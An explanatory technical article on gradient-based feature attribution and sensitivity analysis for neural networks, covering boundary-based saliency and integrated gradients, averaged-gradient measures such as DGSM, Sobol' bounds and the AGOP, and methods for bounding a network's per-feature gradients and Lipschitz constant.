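If a network's gradient varies smoothly, it is close to the normal near the decision boundary. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) shows that for any angle, however small, the gradient stays within that angle of the normal at the nearest boundary point when the input is close enough to the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues restate this result.

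Proposition 1 of Wang and colleagues puts a number on the difference. Let x′ be the nearest boundary point to x. Suppose that between x and any point within a radius δ, the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance to that point. If x′ lies within the radius, then

‖n − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖,

where n is the normal at x′. In words, the gap between the gradient and the normal is at most the distance to the boundary times the rate at which the gradient changes. The proof takes one line, because Wang and colleagues use the gradient at x′ as the normal, and the assumption limits how much that can differ from the gradient at x.

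The curved example reaches this limit. The gradient of x₁x₂ − 1 is (x₂, x₁), which changes by one unit per unit of distance, so λ = 1 and the gap can be at most 0.662. The gradients at the two points, (1, 3) and (0.342, 2.923), differ by 0.662. The angle between them is only about 12°, because this difference is small relative to the first gradient's length of 3.16.

In the ReLU example, the limit is too loose to be useful. The gradient jumps by 4 at a distance of 1, so λ = 4 and the limit is 4 × 1.7 = 6.8, nearly seven times the gradient's length.

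The vector n in the proposition does not have length 1, so the gap scales with the logits. Dividing all of a network's logits by 100 divides the gap by 100, without changing any decision or angle. A small gap is therefore evidence of alignment only if it is small compared with the gradient.

The gradient can also point in exactly the right direction but have a misleading length. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) analyses two equally common classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds of equal spread. For the ideal classifier, the gradient of the class probability is parallel to the boundary's normal at every input. Its length is greatest on the boundary and shrinks on either side. If the logit difference grows by 2 per unit of distance, the gradient's length is 0.5 on the boundary but only about 0.005 at a distance of 3. The features' relative importance is the same at both places, so comparing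 raw gradient sizes between inputs would be misleading.

### Attributions taken from the boundary

If the gradient at the input is a poor guide to the nearest decision boundary, one can compute the gradient at the boundary instead. For their boundary-based saliency map, Wang and colleagues search for the nearest input that the network classifies differently, then take the gradient of the original class's logit there. Because they use one logit rather than the difference between two, the result may not be exactly normal to the boundary.

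Boundary-based integrated gradients was proposed because a single boundary segment may not represent all those near the input. Like standard integrated gradients, it multiplies each feature's average slope along a straight line to the input by the distance the feature moves. However, the line starts at the boundary instead of at a fixed reference such as a black image.

The boundary-based saliency map for g in the ReLU example is (1, −4). The gradient is (1, −4) along about 39% of the line from (−0.41, 1.65) to (0, 0), and (1, 0) along the rest. The average gradient is therefore (1, −1.57), and multiplying it by the changes in x₁ and x₂, 0.41 and −1.65, gives scores of 0.41 for x₁ and 2.59 for x₂. The scores add up to 3, the value of g at (0, 0), and x₂ gets a nonzero score even though the plain gradient at (0, 0) is zero for x₂.

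Wang and colleagues tested the methods on a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs, each with a box drawn around the object. The overlap score is the area shared by the box and the pixels with positive attribution, divided by the area that the two cover together. The share score is the fraction of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.

| Method | Standard: overlap | Standard: share | Robust: overlap | Robust: share |
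|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged over noisy copies) | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

Boundary-based integrated gradients scored highest on every measure except the share for the standard model, where SmoothGrad was slightly ahead. But the boundary-based saliency map did no better than the plain gradient on either model, so computing the gradient at the boundary evidently doesn't improve localisation by itself.

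The overlap score also tends to be higher for maps with more positive pixels, even if those pixels are placed at random. If the box covers half the image, a map that is positive at a random half of the pixels scores 0.33, and one that is positive everywhere scores 0.5. Boundary-based integrated gradients probably produce more positive scores because the search for the boundary moves each pixel against its gradient, so the movement back to the input tends to have the gradient's sign. Inside the box, 87% of the method's total attribution on the standard model was positive, compared with 50% for the plain gradient. The higher share on the robust model is better evidence, although a box marks where the object is, not which pixels the network uses.

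In one example, the network labelled a photograph of a black dog and a white dog "Labrador retriever". Integrated gradients from a black image attributed the label to the white dog, while the boundary-based version gave more weight to the black one. Removing the black dog changed the label to "English foxhound", but removing the white dog did not change it.

### Are robust models better aligned?

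Wang and colleagues also measured how far the gradient at each image was from the gradient at the boundary. On ImageNet, the average length of the difference was 8.48 for the standard model and 0.41 for the robust one. They concluded that a robust model's gradients align better with the boundary's normals.

Wang and colleagues can't have normalised these vectors, because two vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2, and the difference here is 8.48. Robust models tend to have smaller gradients, which would shrink the difference even if the angles stayed the same. In slides for their conference talk, they also gave the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle and doesn't depend on length.

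| Data set and measure | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, length of difference | 8.48 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet, cosine distance | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, length of difference | 59.96 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, cosine distance | 0.44 | 0.05 |

The alignment improves, but much less than the raw figures suggest. On ImageNet, the cosine distances correspond to a fall in angle from roughly 44° to 30°. If the gradients at the image and at the boundary are equally long, the length of their difference is that length times the square root of twice the cosine distance. By this estimate, the smaller angle accounts for a factor of only about 1.5 in the 21-fold drop in the difference, and shorter gradients account for the remaining factor of 14. The angle improves much more clearly on CIFAR-10, from about 56° to 18°.

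The improvement is more impressive because the robust model's boundaries are farther away. On ImageNet, the search found them at an average distance of 2.62, compared with 0.55 for the standard model, so the robust model's gradient turned less over a longer path. However, the search found a boundary for only 72% of the images with the standard model and 74% with the robust one. For the rest, Wang and colleagues used the last point the search reached, which had not crossed a boundary.

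The same problem of scale affects measures of how fast the gradient changes. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proposes dividing this rate by the gradient's length, so that a network isn't judged nearly linear just because its gradients are small. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report both versions for CIFAR-10. The raw rate was 600 for a standard network and 0.73 for one they had trained to be robust, a difference of about 800-fold. After division by the gradient's length, the rates were 74 and 1.7, a difference of about 45-fold.

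With these relative rates, Proposition 1 limits the gap to roughly 6.7 times the gradient's length for a standard network and 1.7 times for the robust one, at typical distances to the boundary of about 0.09 and 1.0. The limit would have to be below one gradient length to rule out a right angle between the gradient and the normal, so the proposition guarantees nothing about the gradient's direction for a typical image in either network. The evidence that robust gradients point towards the boundary comes from the measured angles.

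## How are gradients averaged to rank features for a whole model?

To rank features for a whole model, analysts compute the input gradient at many inputs and average the slopes for each feature. The method of averaging matters because a feature's slope can change sign from one input to the next, and a few large slopes can outweigh many small ones.

### Signed, absolute and squared averages

Suppose a model outputs x², where x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The slope, 2x, is negative on the left half and positive on the right, so it averages to zero even though the output depends only on x. A signed average only shows whether raising the feature tends to raise the output. Baehrens and colleagues needed that information to find substructures that cause or counteract mutations, but a signed average is a poor measure of how much a feature matters.

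The mean absolute derivative drops the signs of the slopes before averaging, which gives 1 for x². The root-mean-square derivative is the square root of the average squared slope, which for x² is √(4/3), or about 1.15. The derivative-based global sensitivity measure (DGSM) is the average squared slope without the root, so it ranks features in the same order as the root-mean-square derivative.

Absolute and squared averages can rank features differently, because squaring favours features that matter a lot in rare cases. Suppose one feature has a slope of 1 everywhere, and another has a slope of 5 at a tenth of the inputs and 0 at the rest. The first has the larger mean absolute derivative (1 versus 0.5), but the second has the larger root-mean-square derivative (about 1.6 versus 1).

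Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, tried the root-mean-square derivative on a network whose correct ranking they knew. They generated data from the formula

Y = cos(X₁) + sin(X₂) + 2X₃ + X₄ + X₅/100

plus a little noise, with every feature drawn from a standard normal distribution. The root-mean-square slopes of the formula itself are 0.66, 0.75, 2, 1 and 0.01. The trained network's scores followed this pattern, with X₃ at twice the score of X₄, similar scores for X₁ and X₂, and almost nothing for X₅. A signed average would have missed X₁, because the slope of cos(X₁) is positive as often as it is negative and averages exactly zero.

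Engineers have used slopes to discard unimportant features since at least the 1990s, at first for simulations of physical systems. In 1991, Morris published a screening method that roughly estimates each input's effect from a few runs of the simulation. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) describes the DGSM as an extension of Morris's method and credits Sobol' and Gresham with proposing it in 1995.

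The same screening is very fast with a neural network. Horel and colleagues trained a network to predict credit card defaults from 23 features. Scoring the features over 25,000 customers took half a second, compared with six hours for LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each prediction. About ten features accounted for 90% of the total score. A smaller network trained on only those features had a test error of 18.5%, versus 18.7% for the original, so the discarded features evidently added little.

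### A theorem about knots

The best-known result from averaged gradients is in pure mathematics. A knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that are the same for any two equivalent knots. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds.

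They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict a knot's signature, a whole-number algebraic invariant, from its geometric invariants. The network was right for 78% of knots not seen in training, against a baseline of 25%, so the geometric invariants clearly contained information about the signature. To find out which of them the network was using, they averaged the absolute derivative of the loss with respect to each input over the data set. This score gives little weight to knots that the network classifies correctly with near certainty, because the loss is almost flat for those knots.

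Three inputs stood out: the real longitudinal translation λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the complex meridional translation μ. A new network given only these three predicted the signature as well as the original had.

The mathematicians then worked out how the three belong together. If μ = a + bi, they combine into a single quantity, which Davies and colleagues named the natural slope:

slope = λa / (a² + b²).

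The signature was roughly half the slope. A linear model given only the slope also reached 78%, so the slope contained everything the first network had learned.

Davies and colleagues first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is at most a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. This held on several large data sets, but it failed on knots that they built specifically to break it. The statement they eventually proved is that, for some constant c,

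|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³.

The injectivity radius is another geometric invariant, and it had one of the next-highest gradient scores.

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argues that the network's role was small because it only showed that three numbers largely predict a fourth. With about a dozen inputs, millions of examples and a simple formula at the end, Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough. That is a fair point about the difficulty of the problem, but it doesn't count against the gradient score, which identified the right inputs. The retraining test makes the case convincing because it confirmed the ranking without using gradients. The scores did not reveal the formula, so people who knew the geometry had to work it out.

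Davis accepts that the same objection doesn't apply to the paper's second result, which concerns the theory of symmetry. There each input was a graph with up to 362,880 nodes connected by edges. Davies and colleagues kept the nodes whose loss gradients were in the top 1% and counted the types of edges between them. One type was more common than expected, although the neural network's input didn't include edge types. This led the mathematicians to a way to split each graph into two parts, and then to a theorem about computing a certain polynomial from those parts.

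### From slopes to shares of variance

A steep slope has little effect if the feature hardly varies. The total Sobol' index takes this into account by measuring a feature's importance as a share of the output's variance. To compute it for feature j, one replaces that feature in a random input with a fresh random value and squares the change in the output. The index is half the average of this square, divided by the output's variance.

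A feature's total index includes its interactions with other features. In the model x₁x₂, with both features uniform between −3 and 3, all of the output's variance comes from the interaction between the two features, so each has a total index of 1. Total indices can therefore add up to more than 1, but no single index can exceed 1.

Estimating these indices takes many runs of the model, because each feature needs its own set of fresh values. The DGSM needs only one backward pass per input for all the features together. An inequality connects the two:

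total index of feature j ≤ C × (DGSM of feature j) / (variance of the output).

*Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) gives a short proof. It fixes every feature except j, so that the output depends on xⱼ alone. A function can't vary much if its slope is small everywhere. By the Poincaré inequality, its variance is at most C times its average squared slope, where C depends only on the distribution of xⱼ. Averaging both sides over the values of the other features gives the variance due to feature j, interactions included, on the left and C times the DGSM on the right. Dividing by the output's variance gives the result.

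For a feature that is uniform on [a, b], the smallest valid constant is (b − a)²/π². The bound is then exact for a function shaped like half a cosine wave across the interval. A straight line with slope s has a variance of s²(b − a)²/12, so the bound is too high by a factor of 12/π², about 1.22. For a normally distributed feature, the constant is the feature's variance, and the bound is exact for a straight line.

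The formula Horel and colleagues used shows the difference between slope and variance. All its features have a variance of 1, so C is 1.

| Term | Root-mean-square slope | Bound on share of variance | True share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos(X₁) | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| sin(X₂) | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2X₃ | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| X₄ | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

X₃ is twice as important as X₄ by slope but four times as important by variance. X₁ and X₂ have similar slopes, but X₂ accounts for about twice as much variance.

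The proof requires the features to be independent. If the distribution of xⱼ changed with the other features, the constant for its overall distribution might be too small when those features take certain values. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as are the words in a sentence, so the theorem doesn't cover most image and language models. It is better suited to simulations, where the engineer chooses the inputs' distributions.

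The feature's values must also have no gaps. Roustant and colleagues give the example of a feature that is uniform on the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A model could output 0 on the first interval, rise across the gap, and output 1 on the second. The model's slope is zero at every input that occurs, so the feature's DGSM is zero even though it alone determines the output, and no constant C can correct for this. The same can happen with a yes-or-no column in a data table, where the network's slopes at 0 and 1 need not reflect the difference between its outputs there.

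### The Morris function

Lamboni and colleagues tested the inequality on the Morris function, a standard test formula with 20 features, of which only the first ten have much effect. They gave the features various distributions. They estimated the true total indices from 4.4 million evaluations of the function and the DGSM from 210,000, although they did not set out to compare the computation required. The table shows five of the features.

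| Feature | Distribution | DGSM | Constant C | Bound | True total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 2,857 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| X3 | exponential, mean 0.25 | 31,653 | 0.250 | 7.98 | 0.165 |
| X7 | uniform from 0 to 1 | 6,606 | 0.101 | 0.675 | 0.069 |
| X10 | uniform from 0 to 1 | 1,730 | 0.101 | 0.177 | 0.146 |
| X19 | uniform from 0 to 1 | 54 | 0.101 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

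X2 has a larger DGSM than X10, but its true index is only a fifth as large. The function is steeper in X2, but X2 is rarely more than 0.2 from its average, while X10 ranges from 0 to 1. The constants correct for this, so the bounds rank the two features correctly, and they are close to the true values. The function is linear in each of these two features when the others are held fixed, so theory predicts that the bound is exact for X2 and 1.22 times the true value for X10. The measured ratio for X10 is 1.21.

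For X3, the bound is 7.98, which is useless because no share of variance can exceed 1. The bound for X7 is also ten times too high. The likely reason is that both inputs enter the function through the term x/(x + 0.1), which climbs steeply near 0 and then levels off. (Lamboni and colleagues print this term as x/(x + 1), but only the version with 0.1 reproduces their DGSM for X7.) The slope of this term is 121 times as large at 0 as at 1, so the squared slope is more than 14,000 times as large. A narrow steep stretch therefore dominates the DGSM while contributing only modestly to the variance. Lamboni and colleagues mainly blame the exponential distribution of X3, which occasionally produces large values, but that doesn't explain the bound for X7, which has a uniform distribution. The exponential distribution does worsen the bound for X3, because it puts more of the values near 0.

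A low bound reliably indicated an unimportant feature, and all ten unimportant features had bounds of 0.014 or less. The inequality is therefore useful for discarding features, but a high bound may mean either that the feature is important or that the bound is loose.

Like a single gradient, the DGSM depends on the input's units, and multiplying by the constant also removes this effect. Lamboni and colleagues used a simple model of a river overflowing a dyke, with eight inputs. The flow rate had the highest total index, 0.353, but ranked seventh by DGSM, because one cubic metre per second is a tiny step in a range from 500 to 3,000. Multiplying each DGSM by its constant moved the flow rate to first.

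### Tighter bounds

The bound for the flow rate was 2.8, which correctly ranked it first but was useless as an estimate of its share of the variance. The bounds also ranked the riverbed's downstream level ahead of the dyke's height, although the true indices rank them in the opposite order. Much of the excess came from the constant, which Lamboni and colleagues had calculated with a general formula that often gives a result far above the smallest valid value. Roustant and colleagues developed a way to compute the smallest value numerically. Using that value lowers the bound for the flow rate to about 0.5.

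They also applied it to a detailed 37-input simulation of the river Vienne in France. Earlier work had shown that the bounds for 32 of the inputs were close to zero. For the other five, the new bounds were mostly close to the true indices.

| Input | Bound with older constant | Bound with smallest constant | True total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, section 11 | – | 0.625 | 0.456 |
| Friction, section 12 | – | 0.029 | 0.016 |
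| Slope of riverbed, section 11 | 1.844 | 0.288 | 0.293 |
| Slope of riverbed, section 12 | 0.116 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Flow rate | 1.504 | 0.235 | 0.239 |

The friction inputs are uniform, so their smallest constant was already known. Two of the new bounds are slightly below the true index because of sampling error.

Even the smallest constant can't help with a feature like X7, because the problem there is the shape of the function. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*, multiply the squared slope by a weight that depends on where the feature is in its range. For a uniform feature on [a, b], one such weight is

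w(x) = (x − a)(b − x)/2.

The weight is largest in the middle of the input's range and zero at both ends. This makes sense because a steep stretch in the middle separates one half of the values from the other, while one at the edge separates only a few values from the rest and so adds little variance. With this weight and a constant of 1, the bound is exact for a straight line. For X7 in the Morris function, the weight would lower the bound from 0.675 to about 0.14, compared with a true index of 0.069.

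The ideal weight depends on the shape of the feature's effect, which is usually unknown. Heredia and colleagues therefore also estimate the shape from a sample of 150 runs and use the estimate to build the weight. In one test model with five features, the ordinary bound for the most important feature was above 1, and only the estimated weight gave a useful bound. The theory behind this weight requires an effect that only rises or only falls. In a model of the dyke's yearly cost, the effect of the dyke's height doesn't meet this condition, and the bound for height remained loose.

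Derivatives can also give estimates of the Sobol' indices instead of upper limits. *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (2025) writes the model as a sum of simple functions whose derivatives form a similar set. It uses both the model's outputs and its gradients to determine the terms of the sum, then calculates the indices from those terms.

*On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (Heredia, 2026) partly removes the assumption of independence. Features within a block may depend on each other, as long as the blocks are independent. In the dyke model, one block held the flow rate and the riverbed's friction. When the dependence within blocks had the form found in a multivariate normal distribution, the weighted bounds were tighter than the ordinary ones for every block. However, each block gets only one score, which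 doesn't show which of its features matters. In a photograph, almost every pixel is correlated with others, so the whole image might have to be treated as one block.

### The average gradient outer product

The DGSM treats each feature separately, while the average gradient outer product (AGOP) also records how the slopes of different features are related. The AGOP is a matrix with one row and one column per feature. The entry for features j and k is the product of their slopes, averaged over the data, so the diagonal entries are the features' DGSMs.

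Suppose a model's output depends only on the difference x₁ − x₂. The slope for x₂ is then always the negative of the slope for x₁. If the squared slopes average 4, the AGOP is

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | −4 |
| x₂ | −4 | 4 |

The diagonal shows that the two features matter equally, but the other entries are needed to see that their effects cancel if both rise by the same amount.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that training makes WᵀW proportional to the AGOP, where W is the table of weights from the features to the first layer of units. WᵀW is a square table of the same size as the AGOP, and each entry on its diagonal is the sum of the squared weights leading out of one feature. They propose that the same relationship holds at each later layer, using that layer's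 weights and the gradients with respect to its inputs.

Some resemblance between the AGOP and WᵀW follows from the chain rule. The gradient with respect to the features is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to the totals that the first layer's units receive. The AGOP is therefore WᵀKW, where K is the average outer product of the latter gradient with itself. If K were a multiple of the identity matrix, the AGOP would be proportional to WᵀW. K generally isn't, so how closely the two match has to be measured by experiment.

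The two tables matched closely at the first layer of networks that recognised a stubble shadow, a necktie, a smile or rosy cheeks in photographs of faces, with correlations from 0.970 to 0.998. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 sets of tabular data, and the median correlation was above 0.85. They proved the proportionality only for special training schemes that adjust one layer at a time. Their experiments used fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. In the tabular tests, they started the first layer's weights near zero to limit the influence of the starting values.

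If the proposal is right, a feature with a high average squared slope is one that the network has learned to amplify, whether or not it is a sensible cue. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this to expose a shortcut in a network that detected lipstick in photographs with 90.8% accuracy. The diagonal of its AGOP was highest around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2%, to slightly above chance. This test is good evidence that the averaged gradients had identified what the network was using.

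### Can an average explain a single image?

The diagonal of the AGOP can also serve as a saliency map, but the map is the same for every image. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, compared this global map with maps computed separately for each image. A weighted map multiplies each image's gradient by the square root of the diagonal, so pixels with consistently large gradients count for more.

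The main tests used images of 8 by 8 pixels, in which a four-pixel shape determined the class. The shape stayed in the same place in the first two tests, adding brightness to a random background in the first and multiplying the background in the second. In the third, its position and rotation changed from image to image. Katakam also trained a larger network, ResNet-18, to judge whether most of the objects in a computer-generated scene were metal or rubber. The table gives the average overlap between the highlighted pixels and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

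| Method | Shape added | Shape multiplied | Shape moved | Metal or rubber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| Gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.124 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 | 0.179 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 | 0.109 |
| AGOP, weighted | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.129 |
| AGOP, global | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 | 0.149 |

When the shape multiplied the background, the gradients at its pixels depended on the random brightness behind them. Maps of single images were therefore noisy, and integrated gradients did worse than chance. Averaging over the training set removed most of the noise, and the global map did best by a wide margin. When the shape's position varied between images, averaging spread it over the whole image, so the global map scored barely above chance. Integrated gradients did far better than any other method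 in that case.

Averaging gradients over the data is informative when a feature means the same thing in every input, as with a table column such as age or income, or the geometric invariants in the knot study. The meaning of a pixel usually varies, since it may belong to a dog in one photograph and to the sky in the next. Averaging worked well for the face photographs because the eyes and lips are in roughly the same place in each one.

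The network in the first three tests had only 234 parameters, so those results may not carry over to practical image models. In the test with ResNet-18, integrated gradients scored below a random map, and the global map scored only slightly above it. Katakam considers this test a confirmation because the global map beat integrated gradients by 37%. Katakam also checked whether each map's highest-scoring pixel fell on an object. The global map's pixel is the same in every scene, and it missed in all 500, while a randomly chosen pixel hit an object 16% of the time.

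## How is an upper bound on a feature's gradient computed?

A per-feature upper bound must cover every input in a region, so it has to be computed from the network's weights. An average describes only the slopes at the inputs in a data set. Sampling more gradients can't produce a bound, because the slope may be steeper at an input that wasn't sampled.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

Consider a network with a single output, such as a logit difference, and three tables of weights, W₁, W₂ and W₃. By the chain rule, the derivative for feature j is

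∂f/∂xⱼ = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ wⱼ.

Here wⱼ, column j of W₁, holds the weights leading out of feature j. The diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold the slopes of the units in the two hidden layers.

Reading from right to left, the vector wⱼ passes through one layer at a time. Multiplying a vector by a weight table can lengthen it by at most the table's spectral norm, which is its largest stretching factor. Multiplying by D₁ or D₂ can't lengthen it at all, because a ReLU unit's slope is 0 or 1. Therefore

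|∂f/∂xⱼ| ≤ ‖wⱼ‖ × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₃‖,

where ‖wⱼ‖ is the column's length and the other two factors are spectral norms. A deeper network only adds more factors. Replacing ‖wⱼ‖ with the spectral norm of W₁ gives the layer-product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

Only the first factor differs between features, so the bound ranks them by their first-layer weights, regardless of the later layers. Many image networks begin by sliding the same small filters across the image one pixel at a time. Away from the edges, every pixel in a colour channel then has the same first factor and therefore the same score.

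The bound takes little computation. The usual way to find a spectral norm is power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by the weight matrix and then by its transpose, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early can make the product of the layers' norms slightly too small to be a valid bound.

Other activation functions multiply the bound by their own largest slope at each layer. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a largest slope of 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid, though earlier work had put the sigmoid's at 1. The largest slope of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is about 1.13, so twelve GELU layers raise the bound more than fourfold.

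Many modern networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block has a Lipschitz constant of K, the sum has a constant of at most 1 + K. Fifty such blocks with K = 1 give a bound of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

### A network with two units

A small ReLU network shows where the bound loses accuracy:

f = ReLU(x₁ + 5x₂ + 10) − ReLU(5x₂ + 10).

The first-layer columns are (1, 0) for x₁ and (5, 5) for x₂, with lengths 1 and √50. The output weights form a single row, (1, −1), so their spectral norm is the row's length, √2. Multiplying each column's length by √2 gives bounds of about 1.4 for x₁ and 10 for x₂.

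Another bound multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the feature to the output, then adds the products. This gives 1 for x₁ and 5 + 5 = 10 for x₂. With one hidden layer and one output, this path sum is never larger than the product of norms, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In deeper networks it can be much larger. For example, a layer with the weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) multiplies the norm bound by √2 but can double the path sum.

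The true slopes depend on which units are on, and each of the four patterns occurs for some inputs.

| Units that are on | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 5 |
| Second only | 0 | −5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The largest slopes over all inputs are 1 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. Both simple bounds give 10 for x₂ because they leave out the signs of the weights. The paths through the two units contribute 5 and −5, which can cancel but cannot add up to 10.

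If both features are restricted to values between −1 and 1, the first unit receives between 4 and 16 and the second between 5 and 15, so both are always on. Within this square, f = (x₁ + 5x₂ + 10) − (5x₂ + 10) = x₁, so the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are exactly 1 and 0. A bound of 10 for x₂ is valid here, even though the output doesn't depend on x₂.

### Tracking which units can switch

Fast-Lip, a 2018 method described by Luo and colleagues, automates this reasoning. It first computes the range of values that each unit can receive in the region, then sorts the units into those that are always on, always off, or may switch.

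In a network with one hidden layer, each unit has a path weight for feature j, which is the weight from the feature to the unit times the weight from the unit to the output. The method adds the path weights of the always-on units, with their signs, and ignores the always-off units. The highest possible slope is this sum plus the positive path weights of the units that may switch, and the lowest is this sum plus their negative path weights. The bound is the larger of the two slopes' absolute values.

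In the square, both units are always on, so the bounds are 1 + 0 = 1 for x₁ and 5 − 5 = 0 for x₂, which match the true slopes. If either unit may switch, as when the region includes all inputs, the slope for x₂ lies between 0 − 5 and 0 + 5, and the bound of 5 is again exact.

The bound can change abruptly with the size of the region. If both features range from −r to r, the input to the first unit is at least 10 − 6r, which is negative once r exceeds 5/3. The bound for x₂ is therefore 0 when r is below 5/3 and 5 when r is above it.

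The bound can still be too high because the method treats units as if they switched independently. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. In a region around x = 0, both units may switch, and each has a path weight of 1, so the bound is 2. The slope could reach 2 only if both units were on at once, which is impossible.

### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

The exact calculation is hard because it must exclude patterns that no input can produce. A network with 100 units that may switch has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰.

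Luo and colleagues cite two proofs that a network's Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so an algorithm that was fast for every network would also quickly solve a huge class of problems that have no known fast method. In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis proved that even approximating the constant is intractable in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. Both results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out good bounds for particular networks.

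Jordan and Dimakis also developed an exact method, LipMIP. It represents each switching unit by a variable that is 0 or 1 and links these variables to the input, which excludes patterns of 0s and 1s that no input can produce. A standard integer-programming solver then solves the problem.

The computing time soon becomes prohibitive. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested LipMIP on three-layer networks with 16 features. With 32 units per hidden layer, LipMIP found the exact constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds. With 64 units, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its best upper bound was 103. Multiplying the layers' norms gave an upper bound of 33 almost instantly.

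CLEVER takes less computation than methods that guarantee an upper bound. It samples gradients in a region and fits a distribution to the largest ones to estimate the maximum. Luo and colleagues note that its estimates are often close and that it scales to large networks, but it can't guarantee that no steeper slope exists.

### Passing bounds through many layers

In a deep network, Fast-Lip's first step, finding each unit's range, also introduces error. The simplest method, interval propagation, computes each unit's lowest and highest values from the ranges in the previous layer, ignoring any connection between the units in that layer. In the two-unit network, one unit outputs between 4 and 16 in the square and the other between 5 and 15, so interval propagation puts f between 4 − 15 = −11 and 16 − 5 = 11, although its true range is −1 to 1.

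Suppose another layer contains the unit ReLU(f + 2). The true range of its input is 1 to 3, so the unit is always on. Interval propagation gives a range of −9 to 13, which implies that the unit could be on or off, and this loosens the bound on every derivative that passes through it.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by keeping formulas instead of numbers. It writes each unit's output as a linear function of the layer before, substitutes backwards to the input, and only then computes the minimum and maximum. In the square, the two formulas are x₁ + 5x₂ + 10 and 5x₂ + 10. Their difference is x₁, which has the correct range. A unit that may switch has no single linear formula, so the method places one line above its output and another below it. If the unit's input v ranges from −2 to 2, the upper line can be v/2 + 1.

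Shi and colleagues extended this technique from the network's outputs to its derivatives. The chain rule works backwards through the network, repeatedly multiplying a partial result J by a unit's slope, which may be anything from 0 to 1 if the unit can switch. If J lies between −1.5 and 1.5, an earlier method, RecurJac, bounds the product by the constants −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues instead use the lines J/2 − 0.75 and J/2 + 0.75, which are half as far apart. Because these bounds still depend on J, terms can cancel in later steps. They proved that no other pair of straight lines is tighter.

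If time allows, the method can also use branch and bound. It picks a unit that may switch, splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and one where it is off, and bounds each case separately. The larger of the two bounds is valid for the whole region. The method then splits the remaining case with the largest bound in the same way.

For the smallest network in the LipMIP comparison, the method gave a bound of 12.28 in 7 seconds without splitting, and the exact value of 12.13 in 8 seconds with splitting. The table shows results for larger networks, averaged over small regions around 100 test images, and smaller values are closer to the true constant. The constants allow every pixel to change by up to the same amount, so they measure the largest sum of the absolute derivatives over all pixels.

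| Network and images | Product of layers | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, fully connected, MNIST digits | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 |
| 4 layers, convolutional, MNIST digits | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 |
| 4 layers, convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 |
| 6 layers, convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 |
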